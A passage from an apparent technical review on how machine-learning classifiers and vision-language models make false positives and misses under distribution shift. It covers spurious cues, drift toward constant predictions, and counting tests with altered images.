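| Feature only | 0.174 | 4% | 19% |
| Neither | 0.013 | 1% | 76% |

The probability is above one half exactly when the cue is present, whatever the real feature indicates, so the most accurate rule follows the cue. In training, this rule is right 95% of the time, and its FPR and miss rate are both 5%, so its errors do not tilt either way.

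Now suppose people use the model on photographs where 60% of the negatives have the cue, perhaps because they work in farming country. The rule classifies all of these negatives as positive, so the FPR rises from 5% to 60%. The miss rate stays at 5%, and precision falls from 95% to 61%. The base rate is still 50%, so the label-shift formula gives no correction.

A rule that used only the real feature would have been right 80% of the time in both settings, while the rule based on the cue is right 95% of the time in training and 67.5% afterwards. A developer who chooses by training accuracy therefore picks the rule that does worse in use, and more training data of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

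*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information beyond the core feature during training but not in use. The cue in the example fits that definition only if it becomes equally common in both classes, for instance if 95% of negatives have it too. When 60% of negatives have it, the cue still carries some information, but the FPR has already risen twelvefold.

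### When the same rule misses cases

In the reverse case, the negatives stay as they were but only 40% of the positives have the cue, perhaps because the animals are now indoors. The same rule then misses 60% of the positives, while its FPR stays at 5%.

If a rule predicts positive whenever a cue is present, its FPR is the share of negatives that have the cue, and its miss rate is the share of positives that lack it. The FPR therefore rises when the cue becomes more common among negatives, and the miss rate rises when the cue becomes less common among positives. Both directions reverse if the cue went with negatives in training and the rule predicts negative when it is present. More generally, the FPR of any fixed rule rises when a shift moves negatives, on balance, into the region the rule labels positive, and its miss rate rises when a shift moves positives, on balance, into the region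 it labels negative.

Both can happen in one model. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) sorted photographs into the same four groups as the example, by whether an object and an associated cue were present. Llama-3.2, a vision-language model, recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but only 83% in unusual settings such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. GPT-4o-mini's recognition rate for objects in COCO photographs fell from 88.0% with the cue to 67.6% without it. *SpurLens* selected the cue that made the largest difference for each object, so these figures describe strong cues rather than typical ones.

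In the worked example, the cue's presence is as strong a sign of a positive as its absence is of a negative, but many cues are asymmetrical. Suppose a cue appears in 15% of positives and 0.1% of negatives. Its presence adds ln(0.15/0.001), or 5.0, to the log-odds, more than the grass did, but its absence subtracts only 0.16. Such a cue can produce many false positives when it appears without the object and hardly any misses when it disappears.

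Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (*Spurious Features Everywhere*, 2022) found a real case in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A bird feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds, and hummingbird feeders appear in no other class. Image classifiers labelled pictures of feeders as "hummingbird" even when there was no bird in them. Neuhaus and colleagues call this a "spurious class extension" and note that it need not lower test accuracy, since an ordinary test set contains few feeders without hummingbirds.

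A cue with the opposite profile, present in 99.9% of positives and 85% of negatives, produces misses instead. Its presence adds only 0.16 to the log-odds, but its absence subtracts 5.0. Whether a model tends towards false positives or misses under shift therefore depends partly on whether a cue appeared almost only in positives or in almost all of them.

When two classes share a cue, a false positive for one is also a miss for the other. In ImageNet, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more of the training pictures with jets show fireboats. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, a classifier therefore associates the jets with fireboats and can label a fountain as a fireboat. Class frequencies and the cue act together here, because the classifier assigns ambiguous cases to the class that appears more often with the cue.

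### Cues weaker than the real feature

The cue in the worked example decides every case because it is the stronger of two yes/no features. With graded features, a weaker cue also affects the decision. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a model in which the cue and the real feature are both measurements that follow bell curves with a spread of 1. Each measurement's curve is centred above zero for positives and the same distance below zero for negatives. That distance is the measurement's strength, and the most accurate linear rule weights each measurement by its strength.

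When the real feature has strength 2 and the cue has strength 1, the rule has an FPR of 1.3% in training. If the cue then reverses among negatives, so that it points towards the positive class, the FPR rises to 9%. If the strengths are swapped, the training FPR is still 1.3%, but the same reversal raises it to 91%. The two models are equally accurate in training, so their training accuracy can't be used to tell which is more exposed to this shift.

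### Rules that tie on the training data

In the worked example, the training data favoured the cue, but often they favour neither the cue nor the real feature. Suppose that both are present in every training positive and absent from every training negative. A rule that uses only the cue and a rule that uses only the real feature then give the same answer on every training case and every test case from the same source, so accuracy on those cases cannot distinguish them. If 60% of the negatives later have the cue but not the real feature, the cue rule has an FPR of 60% and the other an FPR of zero.

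In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. To illustrate this, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position or the number of white pixels alone was enough to solve the task. The network learned to use position, and it did no better than guessing once position no longer matched shape.

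Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network could not have inferred the intended rule from those pictures. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. So what a model learns from ambiguous data depends on its design as well as on the data.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on test data from the training source. It contrasts this with "structural" failures, where the most accurate model has to use the cue, as in the grass example. Its structural example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink could carry information that the rest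 of the image lacked. In use, the marks would be missing, so the expected error is a missed cancer. Ink around a harmless mole would lead to a false positive.

To test how much models can vary under the same training procedure, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an ImageNet classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures gave almost no indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

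Training copies of a model with different seeds can help distinguish failures forced by the training data from those due to underspecification. If the data force the model to use a cue, the copies should share the same defects, whereas underspecification allows them to differ. The test is imperfect because a training method can also favour the same cue every time, even when others fit the data equally well. Neuhaus and colleagues found that most of the misleading cues they identified with one ImageNet model also misled a wide range of others.

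### What breaks the tie

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out formally that a training objective measured on one distribution does not, by definition, determine performance on another. Several theoretical results suggest that simplicity often does. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small neural network that can use either a real signal or a misleading cue. The real signal requires comparing two inputs, because the answer is positive when exactly one of them is on. The cue is a single quantity that the network can use directly. The paper proves that the cue comes to dominate under standard training when its correlation with the answer is as strong as possible, and that it suppresses the real signal in the process.

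*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of training, a network learns the cue faster than the core feature early on if the cue is frequent and has the stronger signal. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) summarises earlier theory showing that cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective for classifiers, favours rules that separate the classes by the widest margin. Such a rule can put weight on an imperfect cue even when the core feature alone predicts every answer.

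When a model sees a cue also affects how much it relies on it. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found that image models tended to rely on texture when texture predicted the label well early in training. Making the pictures blurrier or noisier did not prevent this if texture still predicted the label. Weakening the cue early on reduced the reliance, but later training on pictures with a strong cue quickly reversed this improvement.

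These results are not enough to predict which cues a model will learn. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents that could call a search tool or run Python code. In one condition, the researchers added markers suggestive of search to some of the factual training questions. When the same markers appeared in mathematics problems, where searching was useless, unnecessary searches rose by as much as 39.2 points. In the reverse condition, markers suggestive of code appeared in mathematics problems during training and in factual questions at test time. Unnecessary Python calls rose by at most 3.8 points, even though the imbalance in the training data was the same in both conditions.

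### Predictions by type of shift

The table below assumes a fixed model and threshold, and a constant base rate except under label shift. It also assumes that the cue was associated with positives in training and that the model relies on it. Photographs that show such a cue without its usual object are a form of covariate shift, because the picture still determines the correct label. For concept shift, the table assumes that the model treats reclassified cases as it did before. For example, stricter diagnostic criteria turn some former positives into negatives that the model still flags as positive.

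| Shift | FPR | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift, positives rarer | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |
| Label shift, positives more common | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises |
| Cue more common among negatives | Rises | Unchanged | Falls |
| Cue less common among positives | Unchanged | Rises | Falls |
| Cue reverses in both classes | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Concept shift, narrower definition of a positive | Rises | Little change | Falls |
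| Concept shift, wider definition of a positive | Little change | Rises | Same or higher |
| Inputs unlike any in training | Depends on which side of the threshold they fall | Depends on which side of the threshold they fall | No general prediction |

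## Experiments that move inputs away from the training data

Theory does not predict in general how a model will behave on inputs unlike any in training, but experiments can show which errors are common. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's outputs often approach the best single prediction that ignores the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the class frequencies of the training data.

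### Drift towards a constant

Kang and colleagues call this prediction the optimal constant solution. It is the value *f* that minimises the average training loss,

(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*, *y*ᵢ),

where the *y*ᵢ are the *N* training answers and *L* is the loss. With cross-entropy loss, the constant is the class frequencies, and with squared error it is the average training answer. Some networks predict a bell curve instead of a single number, and for them the constant is the mean and spread of the training answers.

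The experiments used eight datasets, with convolutional networks for pictures and a small transformer, DistilBERT, for text.

| Training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of thing | The same kinds, with synthetic corruptions |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | Ordinary photographs, clip art and art |
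| BREEDS, two datasets of living and non-living things | The same classes, but different subclasses |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Skin lesions | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, faces labelled by age | Blurred faces |

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the shifted inputs were by training a simple classifier to tell them from the training inputs. Their score is the average probability the classifier gives, across the shifted inputs, that an input is shifted. It is 0.5 when the two sets look alike and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. They then measured how far the main network's outputs were from the constant, using squared error or KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions). This distance generally shrank as the score rose, for all three losses and for both pictures and text.

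The paper acknowledges that both measures have limits. A test set containing only one common type of training picture would get a high unfamiliarity score even though the network handles such pictures well. The distance to the constant is informative only if the datasets have similar mixes of answers. The Amazon result is weaker than the others because the researchers kept only misclassified reviews to amplify the shift, and a network is probably less certain about those anyway.

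### Why the input loses its influence

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, then measured the size of this product at each layer. In the later layers, the product shrank as the rotation or noise increased. Training had left the weights responding mainly to a few directions in feature space, and the features of shifted pictures lay increasingly outside those directions.

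When the signal fades, the biases determine the output. The researchers found that a trained network's output was close to the optimal constant when the signal at a late layer was exactly zero. They found the same pattern of fading in a larger ImageNet network, and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the signal.

The networks that predicted a bell curve gave a larger spread on unfamiliar inputs, as the constant requires. This doesn't fit the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs make all outputs smaller, although that could explain the classifiers' results, since their probabilities even out when the scores shrink.

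The paper also analyses a simplified case with two classes and inputs of limited size. The networks have no biases and use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In sufficiently deep and wide networks of this type, training leads towards weight matrices that respond to almost only one direction. The theorem shows that if the features of shifted inputs contain little of that direction at any one layer, the final output will be small. The measurements support the hypothesis that shifted inputs lack this direction, but the theorem does not prove it.

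A second result concerns a model with a single bias, added at the end. With the classes coded as +1 and −1, this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training cases closest to the decision boundary, so it reflects the overall class frequencies only if those cases have a similar mix of classes.

### Which errors this would produce

Kang and colleagues did not report error rates by class, but a small calculation shows what the drift implies. Suppose a classifier is trained on data with 90% common cases and 10% rare ones. A typical rare case has features that are 100 times as likely under the rare class as under the common one, and the reverse holds for a typical common case. Suppose also that the logarithm of this likelihood ratio shrinks toward zero while the class frequencies keep their full weight.

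| Signal remaining | Probability of "rare" for a rare case | Probability of "rare" for a common case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.917 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.526 | 0.011 |
| 25% | 0.260 | 0.034 |
| None | 0.100 | 0.100 |

When less than about 48% of the signal remains, the classifier labels typical rare cases as common. These errors are misses for the rare class and false positives for the common one. With no signal left, the miss rate and the false positive rate are both 100%, yet accuracy is still 90% if the class frequencies haven't changed. Losing the signal would therefore cause false alarms in a detector trained mostly on positives and missed cases in a detector of rare diseases.

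A model can also give its default answer with high confidence. A model trained on the VQA dataset's clock questions would still answer "yes" with a probability of 0.98 when it received no information from the picture.

In CIFAR-10, by contrast, the ten classes are equally common, so the constant prediction gives each a probability of 0.10. Experiments on such balanced data can show predictions drifting towards the constant, but not a bias towards common classes. Testing for that bias directly would require training on classes of unequal frequency and counting the errors for each class.

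### When the default is to abstain

The constant depends on the training objective, so a developer can choose it by changing that objective. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a correct answer earned +1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0. One network learned to predict the reward for each possible answer and for abstaining, and took the option with the highest prediction. On CIFAR-10, the average reward for always naming a given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4), or −3.5. Abstaining always earns 0, so the network abstains by default.

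The researchers compared the reward-predicting network with an ordinary classifier, trained only to name the right class, on four of the picture datasets. The two earned similar rewards on familiar pictures. As the shift grew, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and earned increasingly more than the classifier, which almost never abstained. A third system, with its confidence calibrated on the shifted pictures themselves, gave an upper bound, and the reward-predicting network came fairly close to it.

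The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline, since a user could have set it to abstain below some level of confidence. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available. They aimed to show that two networks with similar performance on familiar data can have different defaults.

The default also depends on the size of the penalty and the class frequencies. If a class makes up a share *p* of the training data, always naming it earns 5*p* − 4 on average, which is positive when *p* exceeds 80%. A penalty of −4 would therefore not prevent false positives for a class that makes up 90% of the data.

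*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models, using the question sets MMLU and TriviaQA. The researchers changed only how they labelled or rewarded the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data (the data used to adapt a trained model to a task). With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the models' answers to unfamiliar questions defaulted to the mix of answers in the unfamiliar training examples. With reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, they defaulted to whatever received the highest average reward across those examples. The frequencies that determine such a model's default answers may therefore be those of a small, difficult part of the data.

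### High confidence far from the data

An earlier result appears to contradict the drift. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input by a large enough factor makes a ReLU classifier arbitrarily confident in some class. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. Scaling up an input eventually moves it into an unbounded region, where it stays. From there, the gap between the highest class score and the others grows in proportion to the distance, and the probability of the top class approaches 1. The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical weights in such a region.

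The theorem does not determine the predicted class, which depends on the direction in which the input moves, so there is no reason to expect predictions to favour common classes.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values have a limited range, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real and artificial pictures. The table gives results for their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The last column is the share of pictures the classifier accepts as familiar when the confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs. For pictures from other sources, this share is the false-positive rate.

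| Pictures | Average confidence | Pass as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 66.7% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 81.8% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Confidence fell on the unfamiliar photographs, as Kang and colleagues' account predicts, but it stayed far above the 10% it would reach if the model's outputs reverted fully to the constant. Outputs can therefore drift toward the constant while most unfamiliar photographs still receive a confident label.

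The two theorems are compatible because they concern different inputs. Kang and colleagues cap the size of the input, while Hein and colleagues let it grow without limit. In a ReLU network without biases, an input ten times as large gives scores ten times as large, so scaling up the input enough turns even a weak response into a confident one.

The effect of a shift depends largely on whether it weakens or strengthens the features the network responds to. In the face-age networks, blur weakened these features, and the outputs moved towards the constant. Impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over a picture, strengthened them, and the predicted ages rose with the amount of noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise acted as a misleading cue and produced errors in one direction, towards old age.

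Adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network, are another exception. Kang and colleagues found that digits altered in this way produced stronger internal signals than ordinary digits, and outputs further from the constant. Hein and colleagues' adjusted noise also raised confidence. An optimiser searching for high scores can therefore find inputs on which outputs do not drift towards caution.

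Classifiers can also be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs whose pixel values stay within the valid range. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their classifiers were 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels back into that range. Across four datasets, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) restrict their claim of unbounded errors to networks that predict numbers and have no normalisation layers. They argue that classifiers converge because probabilities cannot exceed 1. This keeps a classifier's output bounded, but a probability near 1 can still be badly wrong. Normalisation does not seem decisive either, since Kang and colleagues saw the signal fade with and without it.

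Rocha and colleagues give an example for models that predict numbers. A ReLU network that has learned *x*² between −3 and 3 continues beyond 3 in a nearly straight line, approximately 6*x* − 9. At *x* = 6 it predicts about 27, but the true value is 36, so an alarm set at 30 would miss the event. If the true curve instead levelled off outside the training range, the same line would overshoot and cause false alarms.

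### Familiar backgrounds without the object

An unfamiliar picture may still contain a familiar background. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto pictures of land or water. Most waterbirds in the usual training set appear over water and most landbirds over land. The researchers trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of bird apart, then showed them scenes with no bird.

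On average, the classifiers labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". Every answer was bound to be a false positive because the classifiers had no option for "neither", but their choice of label is informative. It usually followed the background, whereas classifiers that had reverted to a constant would have given both types of scene the same label.

Ming and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs of faces. They trained a classifier to distinguish grey hair from other hair, using data in which about 83% of the people with grey hair were men. The classifier then labelled 86.5% of bald men as having grey hair.

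They also tested whether a confidence-type score could identify the birdless scenes as unfamiliar. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary test pictures, 59.9% of the birdless scenes passed when the background carried no information about the type of bird. This rose to 74.4% when 90% of the birds had the matching background. Both figures are averages over four training runs, and results varied by about 12 points between runs, so the increase is uncertain. Even the lower figure is high, probably because the backgrounds were familiar.

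A method that measures distance in the network's internal features let through only 0.8% of pictures with neither birds nor the usual backgrounds, compared with 47.5% for a method based on output probabilities. On the birdless scenes, however, it still let through 69.4%, compared with 74.7% for the other method.

### Hard negatives and hard positives

In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel searched the natural photographs in COCO for two kinds of test case. A hard negative shows an object's usual surroundings without the object, such as a dining table without a bowl. A hard positive shows the object without its usual surroundings, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside, with no sky in view.

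One method found such pictures automatically, using existing outlines of everything in each photograph. Something counts as context for an object if it usually takes up clearly more of the frame than the object in pictures of that object. By this rule, roads are context for cars and grass is context for cows. A second method compared a picture's captions with those typical for the object.

Madras and Zemel trained a separate detector for each of 171 kinds of object or surface. For nearly all of them, the loss was higher on hard positives than on positives in general, and higher on hard negatives than on negatives in general. In the most extreme examples for cars, the detector gave a probability of about 0.07% that a car was present in a picture of a toy car on a living-room shelf (a loss of 7.24), and about 98% for an ordinary street without cars (a loss of 4.08). The researchers chose these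 two pictures because an alternative training method improved results on them most, so they are not typical.

Misleading backgrounds caused both false positives and misses, but the standard detectors did better on hard negatives than on hard positives, so they were more prone to misses. Madras and Zemel attribute this to negatives being the majority, since each of the 12 objects they selected for their benchmark appeared in only 1% to 10% of the pictures.

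Larger and more recent models make such errors too. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO's false-positive rate rises steeply on the hardest version of POPE. This is the same effect, because that version's questions about absent objects are hard negatives.

### Familiar objects in uncommon settings

*FOCUS* (Kattakinda and Feizi, 2022) concentrated on misses. Kattakinda and Feizi collected about 21,000 photographs of ten kinds of object by entering queries such as "ship on grass" into a search engine, and had people label the time of day, weather and location. They then tested eight image classifiers, seven trained on ImageNet and one, CLIP, trained on pictures with captions.

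Accuracy fell for every model as the number of uncommon features rose. The difference in accuracy between common and uncommon pictures ranged from 21.6 percentage points for CLIP to 29.8 for ResNet50, an older convolutional network. An uncommon location lowered accuracy by 15 to 20 points, uncommon weather by 17 to 23, and night-time by 0 to 12. Fog and snow also make objects harder to see, so the weather figures do not measure the effect of misleading context alone.

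Kattakinda and Feizi show three examples in which ResNet50 missed the object, labelling a plane on water "seashore", a dog in a kitchen "dishwasher" and a cat in water "brown bear". They counted any label outside the ten object categories as wrong, though "seashore" may be a fair description of part of a scene. Without a count of the wrong labels, the experiment cannot show how often ResNet50 named an object usually found against that background.

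### When better models do worse

Across large collections of models, those with higher accuracy on familiar data are usually also more accurate on average after a shift, as developers often assume. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of the shifted data where this relationship reverses.

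Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same data. It records each model's accuracy on familiar test cases and which shifted cases the model gets right. An optimiser then searches for a fixed-size subset of the shifted cases on which models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be less accurate. Because the search could find such a subset by chance, the researchers tested each subset on models not used to select it.

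The table gives the largest subset found for each task with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Task | Cases in subset | Share of shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, first hospital | 35,000 | 27% |
| Tumour slides, second hospital | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs from another collection | 800 | 30% |
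| Animals at a new camera location | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all the shifted data and −0.60 in the selected subset. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. Choosing the cases furthest from the training data, measured by another model's internal features, did not reproduce it either. The reversal was weaker but still present when the researchers selected the subset with one family of network designs and tested it on another.

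In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. This claim is stronger than what the correlations show. A correlation of −0.3 means that better models have a modest tendency to do worse, but the best model need not come last.

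Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to misleading cues, which fits the theory that a cue can raise accuracy in training and lower it after a shift. They did not identify the cues, and when they had language models describe the subsets, the results were inconsistent. They also report accuracy without separating false positives from misses. In one case, though, X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest area. The right answer for those patients is presumably "finding", so the additional errors would be misses.

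Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the test with vision-language models that had not been trained for these tasks. The correlations were positive on the selected subsets, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as evidence of robustness, because the models may have seen both the unshifted and the shifted cases in training, or neither. Either way, the experiment would not compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones.

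## Experiments with altered pictures of familiar objects

Developers train vision-language models on so many pictures that outsiders can rarely tell which test pictures are unfamiliar. Researchers can get around this by starting with an ordinary picture of something every model has been trained on, such as a dog, and making a copy with one detail changed, such as a fifth leg. They then ask the model how many legs the animal has in each picture.

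A model that counts legs and a model that only recalls that dogs have four will both answer "four" for a picture of an ordinary dog. If the picture is altered to add a fifth leg, the model that counts will answer "five", while the other will still answer "four". If each number is a class, that "four" is a false positive for the usual class, whereas an answer of "seven" would suggest trouble with counting. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), which uses generated scenes such as a wooden boat in a bathroom, explains that collected photographs are less suitable because they show things that usually go together, so a right answer may come from the image or from recall.

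### Three-legged birds and four-striped logos

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built VLMBias for *Vision Language Models Are Biased*. It is a set of 1,392 pictures in seven groups, with each picture at three sizes. For the animal group, an image generator drew well-known species from the side and then added a leg. People rejected the unclear pictures, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Other groups included logos with an extra stripe and flags with a missing star. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

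The researchers specified the expected wrong answer to each question before testing five models from 2025: GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average across the seven groups, the models answered 17.05% of the questions correctly and gave the expected wrong answer to 75.70%.

| What the models had to judge | Correct | Predicted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1% | 94.1% |
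| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Pieces on a chessboard | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| The odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The last two rows need separate treatment. The illusion questions have only two possible answers, and about half of the illusions were unaltered. The models got 78% of the unaltered ones right and 24% of the altered ones. The researchers invented the grid patterns for the test, so the expected answer came from the neighbouring cells, not from memory. Across the other five groups, the models on average gave the correct answer 9.2% of the time and the predicted wrong answer 87.5% of the time.

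All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures, but that check used only 66 pictures. For illusions, the models had to give the illusion's name and its textbook question and answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 43% right when it had to judge the unaltered illusions themselves in the main test. The perfect score therefore shows that the models knew the subjects, but it is weaker evidence of how well they read ordinary pictures.

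In a yes/no version of the test, with questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models answered correctly for every original picture but only 25% of the altered ones. Counting each wrong answer as a "yes" gives a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 75%.

The errors also recur across runs. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on every question. On average, a model gave its most frequent answer in 93% of runs. At least one of the five answers was right on only 27% of questions.

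In a test with 78 participants, those who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time and gave the usual number 5% of the time. With only a fifth of a second, participants were right 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. People therefore tend to make the same error as the models when they have very little time to look, but much less often.

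### Counts small enough to be easy

Some of VLMBias's questions involve large counts, such as the lines on a Go board, where a model might fail simply because counting is hard. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) kept most counts small. Its 554 pairs, all checked by hand, cover 379 subjects, from parrots to the Starbucks logo. It left out yes/no questions because of the yes-bias that Chan and colleagues had measured. Models instead chose among four numbers: the correct count, the usual count and two others.

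Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while humans averaged 98.9% and 97.5%. On the altered pictures, the models gave the usual count in 39.1% of answers and another wrong count in 11.4%, so the usual count made up 77% of the errors. It would have made up one third if the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options.

Miscounting by one can't explain the difference either. Where an edit changes the usual count by one, as with the five-legged dog, such mistakes could make half the wrong answers match the usual count. But where an edit changes two ears to four, the options are two, three, four and five, and a model that was off by one would never answer "two". The open-ended version, which gave models no options, produced almost the same share of usual answers, 39.3%.

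The human figures somewhat overstate people's accuracy, because each is based on a majority vote among 25 people per picture, while each model answered once. The participants had also passed a trial of ten pictures, six of them altered, so they knew that unusual counts might appear. Neither point explains a gap of 48 percentage points.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor guide to accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, got 64.6% of the altered ones right. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports similar gaps outside counting, with drops of 47.4 points for questions about direction and 42.0 points for spatial relations.

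Bayes' rule shows how prior knowledge can outweigh visual evidence. Suppose one dog picture in 100,000 shows five legs, and the visual evidence a model extracts from an altered picture is 1,000 times as likely with five legs as with four. The odds still favour four by about 100 to 1. A model tuned to ordinary pictures would therefore do best on average by answering "four", but it would miscount the legs of nearly every five-legged dog.

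If this account is right, models should give fewer false positives where the usual count is less certain, and the results by category fit that pattern. For buildings, which vary in their number of chimneys and windows, models gave the usual count in only 9% of answers and were right in 82%. For insects and other crawling creatures, they gave the usual count in 73% and were right in 20%. The difficulty of counting also contributes, because these creatures have many legs. Across the whole set, accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the correct count was two and 20% when it was seven or more.

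### Removed parts and added parts

If errors are judged by parts rather than by counts, the usual answer can be either a false positive or a false negative. Answering "four" is a false positive when the pictured dog has three legs, because it includes a leg that isn't there, and a false negative when the dog has five, because it leaves one out.

The false positives were much more common. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, depending on how many were missing, and for 22% to 36% of those with parts added. The researchers suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an extra one, so models fill the gap from prior knowledge. That seems plausible, because a model can detect an extra horn, but the place where a horn is missing looks like ordinary forehead.

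The test's design may exaggerate the difference between removed and added parts. When an edit removes a cat's only tail, the options are zero, one, two and three, so a model that is off by one can only give the usual answer, "one". When an edit gives a unicorn a second horn, a model that is off by one can answer either "one" or "three". The question "How many tails does this cat have?" may also mislead the model, because it suggests that there is at least one. These problems apply mainly to removals that leave one part or none. A fair comparison would use the same options and the same correct count for added and removed parts.

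Models do not reliably notice additions either. Every animal in VLMBias had an extra leg, and the five models tested still gave the usual number of legs 94% of the time.

### What triggers the usual answer

Knowing that a model often gives the usual answer does not explain why it does so. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore changed one thing at a time and measured the effect on results for the altered pictures. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points, on the multiple-choice questions.

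| Change | Models | Correct answers | Usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This animal" instead of "this parrot" | 16 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some pictures are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Strengthen attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Each change except renaming helped, but none by much. A drop of 4.8 points removes about an eighth of the usual answers.

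Replacing the object's name with a generic one made no difference, so the researchers conclude that the bias comes from vision rather than language. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because a model can recognise a parrot from the picture and then recall a number it learned from text. The picture may therefore trigger the recall without being the source of the knowledge.

Replacing neutral wording with the subject's name did lower accuracy in VLMBias, by an average of 4.75 points across o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the loss came from chess pieces, where accuracy fell by 17.5 points. Accuracy on animals didn't change, but it was already close to zero. A name may add little when the picture already makes the subject obvious, as most of the CounterCount pictures do.

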